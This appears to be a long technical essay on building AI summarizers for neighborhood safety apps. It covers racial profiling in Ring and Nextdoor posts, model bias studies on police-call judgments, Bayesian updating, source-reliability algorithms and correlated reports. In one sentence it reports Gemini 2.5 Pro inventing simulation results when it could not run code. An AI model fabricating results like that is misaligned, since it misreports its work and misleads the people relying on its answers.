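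Calacci and colleagues analyzed the topics of posts on Neighbors and ran a survey experiment, in which researchers vary what respondents see and compare their answers. They concluded that users actively frame the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious. They also found some evidence that residents use Neighbors as a racial gatekeeping tool, particularly in white neighborhoods that border non-white ones. This is compatible with the finding that people in white neighborhoods surrounded by other white neighborhoods post more, because that finding measures how often people post, not what they use their posts for.

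Emergency calls have the same problem, so an app that works only from police radio doesn't avoid it. *Gentrification and Racial Distrust in Communities* covers more than 39 million 911 calls in 14 American cities from 2011 to 2020. As more non-Black residents moved into historically Black neighborhoods, a larger share of the calls about suspicious behavior were "unfounded." The rise was steeper in gentrifying neighborhoods and in those with public spaces where residents were more likely to meet. An unfounded call can still be correct, because a prowler may leave before the police arrive, but that is unlikely to explain why the share rose as new residents moved in.

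Some suspicions are justified. Ed Dorini, a homeowner in Sun Valley, told The Markup that he and his neighbors had used their cameras to help police track down an alleged burglar. They had footage of someone walking through Dorini's backyard, which police could use regardless of what the neighbors thought of the man.

### What an AI model adds

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested how GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet judged real Ring videos. All three models are now several generations old, so the results aren't a guide to current products, but the experiment is still worth copying.

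The researchers chose 928 clips from 2019, each less than a minute long and showing one person. Paid annotators labeled what the person was doing. About 39 percent of the clips showed a theft or break-in, and the rest showed someone waiting at a door, leaving it or talking to a resident. Each model received up to ten still frames and a statement that the person was "unfamiliar." The researchers asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and ran each prompt three times per video.

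The models rarely reported seeing a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5 percent of its answers, and Claude did in about 12 percent. They recommended calling the police much more often. For videos without a crime, GPT-4 did so in 11.9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 38.5 percent and Claude in 43.0 percent.

GPT-4's figure excludes its refusals, and it refused to answer whether to call the police 2,246 times out of 2,784. If a refusal counts as not recommending a call, its rate for videos without a crime falls to 2.6 percent. Claude recommended calling the police in 46.6 percent of its answers about videos that showed a crime, barely more than for videos that didn't, so its recommendations were almost useless for telling whether a crime had occurred.

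After the researchers accounted for activity, time of day, gender and neighborhood, skin tone made no significant difference to GPT-4's or Claude's recommendations. Gemini recommended calling the police 5.9 percentage points less often for people with dark skin, but it also gave ambiguous answers about them 9.2 points more often.

Neighborhood made more difference to the models' recommendations than skin tone did, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from. With other factors held constant, the estimates imply that GPT-4 would recommend calling the police 31.3 percentage points less often in an all-white neighborhood than in one with no white residents. The estimated difference was 15.6 points for Gemini and 9.3 for Claude, though Claude's was not statistically significant. But without those controls, Gemini recommended calling the police more often for videos of crimes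 in majority-white neighborhoods (64.7 percent) than for those elsewhere (51.8 percent). For videos without a crime, no model's rate differed significantly between the two kinds of neighborhood.

The wording of the answers also varied with the neighborhood. Gemini was more likely to use the phrase "casing the property" in neighborhoods where most residents were not white, and GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in majority-white ones. Jain and colleagues didn't adjust this comparison for what the videos showed, so the videos from majority-white neighborhoods may have shown more deliveries. For a summarizer, the wording may matter more than the recommendation, because it is what readers see.

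A more recent experiment, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used emergency calls instead of video. The researchers gave 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of invented 911 calls. Each call had two versions that differed in only one detail about a person's race, religion or gender. The models chose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialized response. The researchers collected 19,800 answers in English and Mandarin.

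The extra detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels when a call described violence in progress and 0.207 levels, about 14 times as much, when the call was ambiguous. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

The bias sometimes lowered a call's priority instead of raising it. When a man left a bag at a subway station, a sign that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English. But similar signs lowered it for a man loitering near a monument, mainly because of large drops in a few models. Race had small effects, which also varied in direction. Describing an aggressive man outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.116 levels in English, while the same description of a man following the caller home lowered it by 0.220. A lower priority can also do harm, because a frightened caller could wait longer for help.

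In their race test, Guey and colleagues compared "a Black man" with a man of no stated race, never with "a white man," so some of the change may come from adding any description at all. They also tested priority levels rather than written summaries. Their main result is still useful to anyone building a summarizer, because the models' bias was concentrated in vague reports, and posts about a "suspicious person" are usually very vague.

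Newer video models still add things that didn't happen. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British police body cameras. In the best system overall, 13.6 percent of the reported events had no support in the recording, and 27.7 percent of the spoken lines were attributed to the wrong speaker. Attributing one person's threat to another could do more damage than missing a word. The recordings came mostly from news outlets and overrepresent serious incidents, so the rates may not apply to doorbell clips. The annotators didn't label anyone's race, so the test can't show whether these errors affect some groups more than others.

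*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), still lists the inconsistent use of social norms among the models' weaknesses, but it cites earlier research on this point and reports no new tests. A company that plans to use a current model would have to run its own version of the Ring experiment, with separate results for each group of people and each type of neighborhood.

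### Making people stop before they post

An app can also try to improve a report before anyone else sees it. Nextdoor tried this in 2016, after press coverage of racial profiling on its site and a long campaign by Neighbors for Racial Justice, a group in Oakland, California.

That April, Nextdoor began testing six versions of a new form in a group of neighborhoods, according to Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%*. Some versions only asked people to consider whether what they saw would still be suspicious if they ignored the person's race. Another asked whether they were reporting a crime or just suspicious activity. Others scanned the draft for hundreds of terms related to race and asked for more information about the person if they found one. The most effective version combined the question about race with the request for more detail. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor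 moves to block racial profiling online* reported that anyone who mentioned race had to add two other physical details, such as shoes or a haircut, before they could post.

To measure the effect, people from inside and outside the company read the published posts that mentioned race. They rated each on a four-point scale from "not profiling" to "definitely" profiling, without knowing which form the writer had used. By the end of the summer they had thousands of posts. Posts with racial profiling were 75 percent less common among people who used the new form than in a control group with the old one. The number of abandoned posts rose by 50 percent.

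Nextdoor's test is good evidence that a few questions can change what people write, and better evidence than most companies offer for a design change. It used a control group instead of just comparing one month with the next, and the ratings were blind, so raters couldn't favor the new form.

But the reduction across all 110,000 neighborhoods may have been smaller than 75 percent. Nextdoor says that figure comes from the most effective combination of forms in its test markets, and the best of several versions usually comes out ahead partly by luck. Earlier that summer, the company had put the reduction at about 50 percent.

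The test also shared some of its assumptions with the form. Nextdoor counted a post as profiling if it described a crime but gave too little detail about the person, and the form required more detail. A writer could therefore pass by describing the person's sneakers, without any better grounds for the accusation. The raters read only posts that contained a term on Nextdoor's list, so a post could go uncounted if its writer deleted the word "Hispanic" but kept "doesn't belong here".

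Nobody knows what was in the abandoned posts. Some people may have seen a real break-in and lost patience with the form, though Nextdoor assumed they had been about to write something racially offensive. The 50 percent increase is relative, so if 10 of every 100 drafts were abandoned before, 15 would be now. The test didn't measure false alarms or misses, and it couldn't show whether fewer people had the police called on them for no reason.

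Chris Bolton, a police lieutenant in Oakland, preferred the new form for practical reasons. He told MPR News that he would much rather hear about tennis shoes with red laces than get only a person's sex and race. That is a good reason to ask for details the writer actually saw. But a compulsory field could tempt people to guess, so it should always accept "I didn't see."

### Separating what someone saw from what they concluded

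Ring went further in 2021, changing its guidelines to require that posts describe actions users had observed or recorded, rather than actions they considered suspicious. This is better than asking for a fuller description, because it concerns what the person did, not what they looked like. Ring also set up procedures to suspend or ban users who repeatedly posted problematic content, according to a civil rights audit by the Policing Project. But The Markup found it unclear how much effort Ring made to enforce the rule. The Los Angeles police emails include alerts from before and after the change, but The Markup's published figures don't separate them.

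A summarizer can apply the rule itself, even when the app that supplies the posts doesn't. In May 2017, a Neighbors user in Brookhaven, Georgia, wrote that a "suspicious character" had come to the house, in a post quoted by Vo (2022), in *Is the Next Misinformation Crisis Fear-Based and Local?*. Seventeen minutes later, the same user posted again and admitted to having "no idea if he is there to sell something or to rob us." The two posts break down like this:

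| Part | What the posts contain | What the summarizer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observed act | A man came to the door, and nobody answered | Keep it |
| Inference | He was suspicious and might have come to rob the house | Remove it |
| Missing detail | Whether he knocked, tried the handle, looked through the windows or went on to other houses | Ask the user |

If the user doesn't reply, the summarizer has only "A man came to a front door and nobody answered." That happens to every delivery driver, so the summarizer should drop it. If the user replies that the man tried the handle, the sentence becomes "A resident reports that a man tried the handle of a front door," which may be worth passing on.

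The same test works for other posts about people. The AI system removes the conclusions and the person's appearance, then checks whether the remaining behavior would seem ordinary if a resident of the street did it. If it would, the system should not send the report. The posts about the man with the sleeping bag and the man in the gray hoodie on Alder Street, who was only running, both fail this test.

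A summarizer should still report a serious act when the description of the suspect is vague. Nextdoor's own example of profiling was a post saying that a dark-skinned man had broken into a car. Residents may well want to know about the break-in, so the summarizer should report it but leave out the description, which fits too many people to identify anyone. It should include the description only if the witness saw the person commit the act and can give several details besides race. Missing-child alerts are a clear exception, because their purpose is to circulate the child's description.

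Developers can build much of this into the step where the software extracts a claim. The form it fills in should have fields for what the person did and who saw it, but not for motive. When the software checks its draft against the original post, it can also reject words such as "lurking" or "casing" that no witness used. The extra questions should apply only to posts about people, so that someone reporting smoke doesn't have to answer them.

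This rule will cause the system to miss some real threats. A burglar may ring a doorbell to find out whether anyone is home, and will look like a salesman while doing it. The system can hold the post for a short time without sending it out, and review it if someone on the same street reports a break-in that afternoon. The post can also stay on the user's own neighborhood page if the app's rules allow it, because the rule only stops the summarizer from repeating it to thousands of other people.

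## How much one report should change the estimate

A post can be false even if its writer describes only what they saw. Before repeating it, a summarizer needs an estimate of how likely the event is and a rule for changing that estimate as reports come in. The base rate is the starting estimate, and Bayes' rule determines how much each report should change it.

### Bayes' rule and the gunshot post

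The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that an event happened with the chance that it didn't. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. When a report arrives, the system multiplies:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the event happened than if it did not. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a / (a + b).

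In an invented example, the base rate for a shooting in one part of a city at this time of night is 1 in 1,000 per hour. Someone posts "gunshots," and a post like that is 30 times more likely in an hour with a shooting than in an hour without one. The odds rise to 30 to 999, a probability of about 2.9 percent. A separate witness then reports seeing a gun, which is 10 times more likely if there was a shooting, so the odds become 300 to 999, or about 23 percent. Responders at the scene then confirm the shooting. Their confirmation is 50 times more likely if there was one, which brings the odds to 15,000 to 999 and the probability to about 94 percent.

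Suppose there were shootings in 20 of the past 20,000 hours in one place, a period of a little over two years. Someone posted "gunshots" in 12 of those 20 hours, or 60 percent. Fireworks and backfiring cars led to such a post in 400 of the other 19,980 hours, or 2 percent. A post is therefore 30 times as likely in an hour with a shooting as in an hour without one, which is the likelihood ratio. But only 12 of the 412 posts, or 2.9 percent, were about a real shooting, a much lower figure than many people would expect.

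So a report can be strong evidence and still probably be wrong. In this example, a builder who reads a ratio of 30 as "right 30 times out of 31" would send 400 false alarms and correctly warn of 12 shootings.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause. If the second witness had only read the first post, that report would have a ratio of about 1 and the estimate would stay at 2.9 percent. The same is true of radio traffic that only repeats what the 911 caller said.

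Some evidence should lower the estimate, most commonly the absence of further reports. Suppose that a second report follows the first within ten minutes for 80 percent of real shootings but only 5 percent of false alarms. If ten minutes pass without one, the ratio is 20 divided by 95, or 0.21, and the estimate falls from 2.9 to 0.6 percent. On a street where people rarely report things, a second report might follow only 30 percent of real shootings, so the ratio would be 0.74 and the estimate would fall only to 2.2 percent. A system that ignores this difference would dismiss real shootings most often where people report least.

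### When the numbers are wrong

Nobody knows a base rate or a likelihood ratio exactly. The table shows how the estimate in the example changes when only one number is wrong.

| True situation | After the post | After the witness | After the responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.9% | 23% | 94% |
| Base rate is 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 60% |
| Base rate is 1 in 100 | 23% | 75% | 99% |
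| The post's ratio is 3, not 30 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 60% |
| The witness's ratio is 2, not 10 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75% |

A base rate that is ten times too high distorts the estimate as much as a ratio that is ten times too high, because the rule multiplies the two. These errors matter most in the middle of the process. After the witness's report, a tenfold error in the base rate in either direction means the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 to 75 percent. Once responders have confirmed the event, the range narrows to between 60 and 99 percent. An app that sends alerts early therefore depends on accurate base rates far more than one that waits.

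Ratios also change with the calendar, so one measured in February will be much too high in July, when fireworks prompt the same posts.

A builder can also easily count the same fact twice. The 3 percent chance of gunfire on Alder Street was for an evening when people had already heard bangs. A builder who multiplies those odds by 30 for a post about bangs gets roughly even odds of a shooting from the bangs alone. The right ratio compares how likely such a post is after gunfire with how likely it is after fireworks. It may be close to 1, since both make people post about bangs.

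There is also a limit to how much one report can prove. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates this limit for reports about which of two urns a colored chip came from. A reporter who is right 90 percent of the time can multiply the odds by at most nine, however clear the evidence they saw. Hoaxes create a similar limit for reports on apps. If someone makes up a shooting in one of every 1,000 hours without one, a post about a shooting can't multiply the odds by more than 1,000, and adding details that a hoaxer could also invent doesn't raise that limit.

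### Where the numbers could come from

Police and fire records are the obvious source for base rates. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a shooting in any given hour means nearly nine shootings a year, which is plausible for a violent district but not for most single blocks. A block with no recorded shootings in two years still needs a base rate above zero, because no report could ever raise an estimate that starts at zero. The builder should blend the block's record with that of the surrounding district and correct for under-reporting.

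A company can estimate likelihood ratios from its own history, as in the 20,000 hours above, by comparing how often a given kind of post appeared when the event happened with how often it appeared when it didn't. The first figure will usually be less certain. Posts appeared for 12 of the 20 shootings, or 60 percent, but with so few shootings the true share could easily be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. The ratio could then be anywhere from 18 to 40, and the probability of a shooting after one post from 1.8 to 3.9 percent. That range is still narrow enough to be useful, because a shooting is unlikely at every value in it.

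Deciding what happened in the past cases is harder, because a report that police call "unfounded" may still have been true. The company should leave unresolved cases out of the main calculation, then repeat it with all of them counted as real and again with all of them counted as false. If the ratio changes a lot, it isn't ready for use.

Asking a language model for the ratios would be quicker but unsafe. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for likelihoods and calculated the ratios from them. The ratio was infinite in 99.0 percent of GPT-4o's cases and 95.6 percent of Claude's. A ratio is infinite when the model assigns the evidence zero probability under the alternative explanation. GPT-4o is an old model and the study wasn't about crime reports, but a single infinite ratio turns any base rate above zero into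 certainty.

### Learning who is reliable without an answer key

Some people report more accurately than others. The app could give their reports a higher ratio if it could identify them, but there is rarely confirmation of whether a report was true, so it can't simply score users on their past accuracy.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a similar problem for patient records, estimating how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Their method, which they called "slow but sure," uses the observers' current error rates to estimate the true answers, then uses those answers to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

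A small invented table shows how this works. An app asks five residents about six possible incidents.

| Claim | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree down on Oak Street | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flooding on Mill Road | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Crash at Fifth and Main | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smoke at the school | No | No | No | No | No |
| Power line down on Elm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
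| Shots behind the laundromat | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simple vote says there were shots, by three to two. To improve on the vote, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Treat the share of "yes" answers as the first estimate for each claim. Shots start at 60 percent.
2. Score each person by the average probability that their answers were right. Ana and Ben get 80 percent. Cal, Dee and Eli each disagreed with everyone else once, so they get 73 percent.
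3. Use those scores to estimate the claims again. A person with a score of 80 percent multiplies the odds by 4 (80 divided by 20), and one with 73 percent multiplies them by 2.75. For the shots, that is 2.75 × 2.75 × 2.75 in favor and 4 × 4 against, or 57 percent. This simplified version starts every claim at even odds, whereas a real system would use the base rate.
4. Return to step 2 with the new estimates.

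| Round | Ana and Ben's score | Cal, Dee and Eli's score | Chance of shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 72% | 5% |
| 4 | 99% | 67% | Under 0.1% |

The algorithm rejected the majority's answer because Cal, Dee and Eli had each made a different mistake on the earlier claims, which exposed them one at a time. If somebody did set off fireworks, this is an impressive result.

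It is also far too confident, because six answers can't show that someone is right 99 percent of the time. If scores are capped at 90 percent, the chance of shots settles at a more sensible figure of about 11 percent.

A wrong majority can defeat the method. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eli all repeat rumors from the same group chat. They agree with each other on everything and disagree with Ana and Ben about the tree, the crash and the shots, and the chat is wrong about all three. In round 1, Cal, Dee and Eli score 80 percent because they keep winning the vote, Ana and Ben score 70 percent, and the estimated chance of shots rises to 92 percent. In round 2 it reaches 99.99 percent. Ana and Ben, who were right about everything, end up with scores close to 50 percent, which is what random guessing would earn.

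Neither more rounds nor more users from the same chat can fix this. The algorithm assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. The answers alone can't show that the three copied one another.

A few known answers can correct this. Suppose the city's crews confirm that a tree fell on Oak Street and that there was a crash at Fifth and Main. The algorithm holds those two answers fixed and starts again. Ana and Ben now score 90 percent in the first round and the others score 60, and the estimated chance that shots were fired drops to 4 percent. An app that can check even a small share of its claims against fire or road records should use the results this way.

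Real users also differ from the five residents because they mostly post when they see something and almost never report that nothing happened. Wang and colleagues adapted the method for such reports in 2012. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes their version, which gives each source two rates instead of one score. The first is the chance that the source reports a claim when it is true, and the second is the chance that it reports a claim when it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the source's likelihood ratio, which is the number Bayes' rule needs. The method also treats a source's silence as evidence, as in the ten-minute example.

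The method works poorly with very large numbers of sources. Each source reports only a tiny share of all claims, so its two rates approach zero and the calculation ends up dividing zero by zero. A neighborhood app has this kind of crowd. The Ring posts that Calacci and colleagues collected averaged about 1.3 per user, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that these methods may not accurately rate sources with only one or two claims.

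One way to handle short records is to treat reliability as uncertain. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) initially treats every level of reliability as equally likely for each source. For a single yes-or-no report, this amounts to adding one right answer and one wrong answer to the source's record. Someone with four right out of five then counts as having five right out of seven, so their report multiplies the odds by 2.5. Someone with 40 right out of 50 has the same success rate, but because their record is longer, their report multiplies the odds by 3.7.

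A newcomer counts as one out of two, however, and so doesn't move the odds. Under that rule, most apps would ignore nearly everyone. It makes more sense to start newcomers with the average record of past first-time posters, then rely on their own history if they build one up. For most users, the ratio will then depend mainly on the kind of report. For example, "I saw a man fall and there is blood" should get a different ratio from "anyone else hear that?"

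### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have dealt with unreliable informants for much longer than apps have. British naval intelligence developed a two-part grade for reports during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that the analyst cannot judge the source, and 6 means that the analyst cannot judge the information.

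The NATO text that Dragos posted online tells analysts to rate the source and the information separately. This guards against the common mistake of judging information by its source. The police chief who phoned Orange about a shooting at Town Hall was as reliable a source as an app could get, but his information came from a bad AI summary. A system that graded only the source would have accepted his report. An unknown source can also provide credible information, such as a stranger who posts clear video of a burning house.

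In practice, analysts tend to match the two grades, so a claim from a good source gets a good number almost automatically. Software can avoid this by basing the letter on the user's record and the number on the claim's agreement with other reports.

The "cannot judge" grades are worth copying too. Under the NATO definition, a new item with no basis for comparison gets a 6. If an app instead gave a new user three stars out of five, the rating would imply that the person is average when the app has no information about them. Most neighborhood posts would be F6, since a person with no record is reporting something nobody else has mentioned yet.

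However, the scale does not define how likely a C3 report is to be true, or how much weight two C3 reports should carry together. In the NATO text, information gets a 5 if it contradicts earlier reports or if it "conflicts with the established behaviour pattern" of a target. The second criterion concerns the base rate, which Bayes' rule accounts for separately. If an app marked a report down for being unusual and then also applied a low base rate, it would count the same doubt twice. The two-part grade is better as a record for human reviewers than as an input to the calculation.

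### How language models weigh sources by default

A builder could instead give the posts to a language model and ask how likely a shooting is. The model would then apply its own weights to the evidence, and researchers have measured several of them.

In an early experiment, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*) gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models were considerably more likely to favor a passage's answer when a line was added at the top saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral didn't help, and sometimes hurt. GPT-4 and the other models tested are now outdated, but this weakness would be serious in a safety app, because anyone can write a post that closely matches the question.

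In a later study, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users, which is a reasonable order. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it over the government's claim.

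The models seemed to respond to the repeated text and not to the number of people behind it. Repeating one user's claim shifted the models' answers by an average of 30 points, almost as much as adding a second user with a copy of the claim (34 points). When Schuster and colleagues put both users' names above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. Instructing the models not to be influenced by simple repetition usually wasn't enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better, and cut the effect in one small model by up to 79 percent. The researchers didn't let the models reason before answering, so newer reasoning models might do better.

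Models may also rely on sources that they would rate as unreliable if asked. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how far models changed their estimates with how reliable each source really was. The correlation was only 0.03, slightly weaker than the 0.07 correlation with the source's popularity. When the researchers asked the models to rate the sources directly, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sources' actual reliability. So the models could partly distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, but hardly used this when changing their estimates. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources by their reliability.

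A model that is told how reliable a source is may still give its reports the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models hints on four-option questions and stated how often the source of the hint was right. A source that is right 25 percent of the time is only guessing and shouldn't change the estimate, while one that is right 90 percent of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 27. The models' estimates did not shift by these amounts.

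AI models discount hearsay surprisingly little. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models an everyday scene, a statement about it, and then a new fact that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced the fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that." Across 15 set-ups, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the first wording moved the models' estimates by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the set-ups, "Someone said" reduced that movement by only 2 to 9 points.

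Jhang doesn't say how big the discount should be. A small one may be right for harmless facts about a street scene, but it would be much too small for the Alder Street post, because the model would trust the report of the man in the hoodie almost as much as if the woman had seen him herself.

A model's preference for certain sources can also outweigh the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as agents that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met more of the user's requirements and the agent chose only one item. When the worse item came from a website the model favored and the better one from a website it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2 percent of the time. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents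 Trust?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for news stories, which models selected largely by outlet. An app that mixes partner alerts with neighbors' posts could easily bury a neighbor's accurate post in the same way.

### Leaving the weighing to the model or doing it outside

The case for trusting the model is stronger than these experiments suggest, because the newest models are very good at the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, gave models the base rates and likelihoods, and asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. Every model did badly without reasoning, but the best came close to the exact answers with it. On a harder version that needed a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but came close to the correct answers when it could.

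Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, found the same skill in newer models. When told exactly how a set of reports had come about, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost perfectly combined reports whose errors were independent. An instruction to count each source only once made both models less accurate because it led them to discard useful evidence.

But these tests gave the models the numbers, which a neighbor's post doesn't include. Once a builder has measured the base rate and the ratios, only a few multiplications remain, and ordinary software does those instantly and without error. Filbry and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models often wrote thousands of words rechecking an answer they already had.

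Consistency is another reason to keep the calculation outside the model. When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. For example, a model might give one event a 60 percent chance and its opposite 50 percent. The contradictions mostly disappeared in the stronger models when the questions were asked in a single conversation. A summarizer may well handle each new report in a separate call, so it needs a stored estimate that every call starts from. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping such a record, even though they favor giving models more freedom than current systems do.

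Models can also ignore the base rate. In an experiment in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), researchers gave a model 25 facts for and 25 facts against a claim it strongly believed. The evidence canceled out, so the model should have kept most of its original belief, but its estimate fell to 0.51. Combining the belief and the evidence with an explicit Bayesian formula gave 0.74. For a rare event like a shooting, the same error would push a tiny probability up toward 50 percent.

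*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of ways for an AI agent to keep track of conflicting statements. A Bayesian calculation with a separate reliability figure for each claim scored 100. A capable language model that read all the statements scored 90, and a method that kept the most frequent statement scored 46. But when every claim had the same reliability, the Bayesian method did no better than keeping the latest statement. Weighing statements outside the model is worthwhile only if the reliability figures reflect real differences.

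*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a search system that gives government sources a starting weight of 0.90 and user-generated content a starting weight of 0.40. After ten queries with simulated feedback, the government weight rose to 0.995 because government pages kept appearing among the top results. User-generated content never appeared there, so its weight never changed. In a safety app, a rule like this would keep residents' posts at the bottom however accurate they were.

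Software outside the model should therefore do the weighing, using ratios from the app's own records. The model is still needed to classify posts, because ordinary software can't distinguish "I saw him fire" from "my cousin says he fired." The model can assign each post to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "heard a bang," "saw a gun," "saw an injured person" or "repeats someone else." The software then looks up the ratio for that category and updates the stored odds. A fixed set will miss some useful details, so the model should also be able to choose "none of these" and send the post to a person.

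The company should measure the ratios using the labels the model assigns, not labels that staff assign by hand. Suppose staff find reports that say the witness saw a gun in 30 percent of the hours with a shooting and 3 percent of the hours without one, which gives a ratio of 10. If the model sometimes drops the "no" from "saw no weapon," it might assign the "saw a gun" label in 6 percent of the hours without a shooting, and the real ratio would be 5. In the gunshot example, the estimate after the second witness would then be 13 percent instead of 23. Measuring the model's own labels includes its mistakes in the ratio, but the company has to measure again whenever it changes the model.

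## When many reports are really one

If twenty reports have a single cause, a system that applies a likelihood ratio once for each report will get the wrong answer, even if the ratio was carefully measured. Neighbors' reports often share a cause. One person may copy another's post, several people may hear the same ambiguous noise, a headline may lead a whole town to expect the same thing, or one author may run many accounts.

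On Alder Street, the woman who posted and the man who called 911 heard the same bangs. Their reports corroborate each other, meaning that they agree and neither person got the claim from the other, but they corroborate only that there were bangs. If fireworks prompt such reports as readily as gunfire does, even twenty of them would leave the chance of gunfire at 3 percent.

### The effective number of reports

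Survey statisticians have a similar problem, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. They estimate how many independent answers a set of related answers is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the average correlation between the errors in any two reports. At r = 0, knowing about one person's mistake doesn't help predict another's, and at r = 1 they always make the same mistake. Twenty reports with r = 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent reports (20 ÷ 10.5).

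The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the truth. If each of n independent measurements has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective number.

| Reports | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
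|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

As the number of reports grows, the effective number of independent reports approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a million reports count as no more than two.

To use this with Bayes' rule, a builder can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. In the earlier example, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a post about gunshots has a ratio of 30. Three independent posts would bring the probability of a shooting to 96 percent. With r = 0.5, the same three posts count as 1.5 and bring it to 14 percent, and twenty posts bring it to only 39 percent. This shortcut is exact for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, but approximate for yes-or-no reports.

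The company can estimate r from pairs of past reports that it knows to be true or false. Suppose each report is wrong 20 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, both reports would be wrong in 4 percent of pairs. If both are wrong in 12 percent, r is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. The company has to measure shared errors rather than agreement, because independent reports also agree when both are correct.

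An r measured in a quiet month will be too low once a rumor starts spreading. The formula also works badly when only some of the reports are copies. If 17 of 20 reports copy one post and the other three are independent, the average correlation is 0.72 and the formula gives 1.4 effective reports. A system that recognized the 17 copies and counted them as one report would have four. The formula gives a lower number because it measures what a simple average of all 20 reports is worth, copies included.

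Whatever r is, false rumors limit how much a burst of posts can raise the probability of a shooting, just as hoaxes limit how much a single post can. If a false rumor produces twenty or more posts about a shooting in one of every 500 hours when there isn't one, twenty posts can't raise the probability in the example above past about 33 percent.

### Seattle's windshields

In April 1954, people in Seattle reported thousands of damaged windshields, and the glass did have small pits in it. Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen studied the scare in *Diffusion and Belief in a Collective Delusion* (1958), which Neiwert (2003) quotes at length.

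On March 23, Seattle newspapers began covering damaged windshields in a city 80 miles to the north, where police suspected vandals. By April 14, the count in several towns had reached 500 or more cars, according to The Oregon Statesman's *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954). Officials had concluded that the culprits were attacking from the sidewalk or using a missile with a curved path, although they had not yet established that anyone was attacking the cars.

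That evening the damage reached Seattle, starting with three cars at Sixth Avenue and John, according to Seattle Met (2020). Over two days, 242 people phoned the police about more than 3,000 cars, or about 12 cars per call, since many calls came from places like parking lots and service stations. A system that counted each car as a report would have made the evidence look about twelve times as large as it was, even if all the callers were independent.

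The mayor appealed to the governor and to President Eisenhower on April 15. According to The Japan Times (2024), people suspected fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, sand-flea eggs, cosmic rays and a navy radio transmitter. Police received 46 calls on April 16 and ten on April 17, after which the calls stopped.

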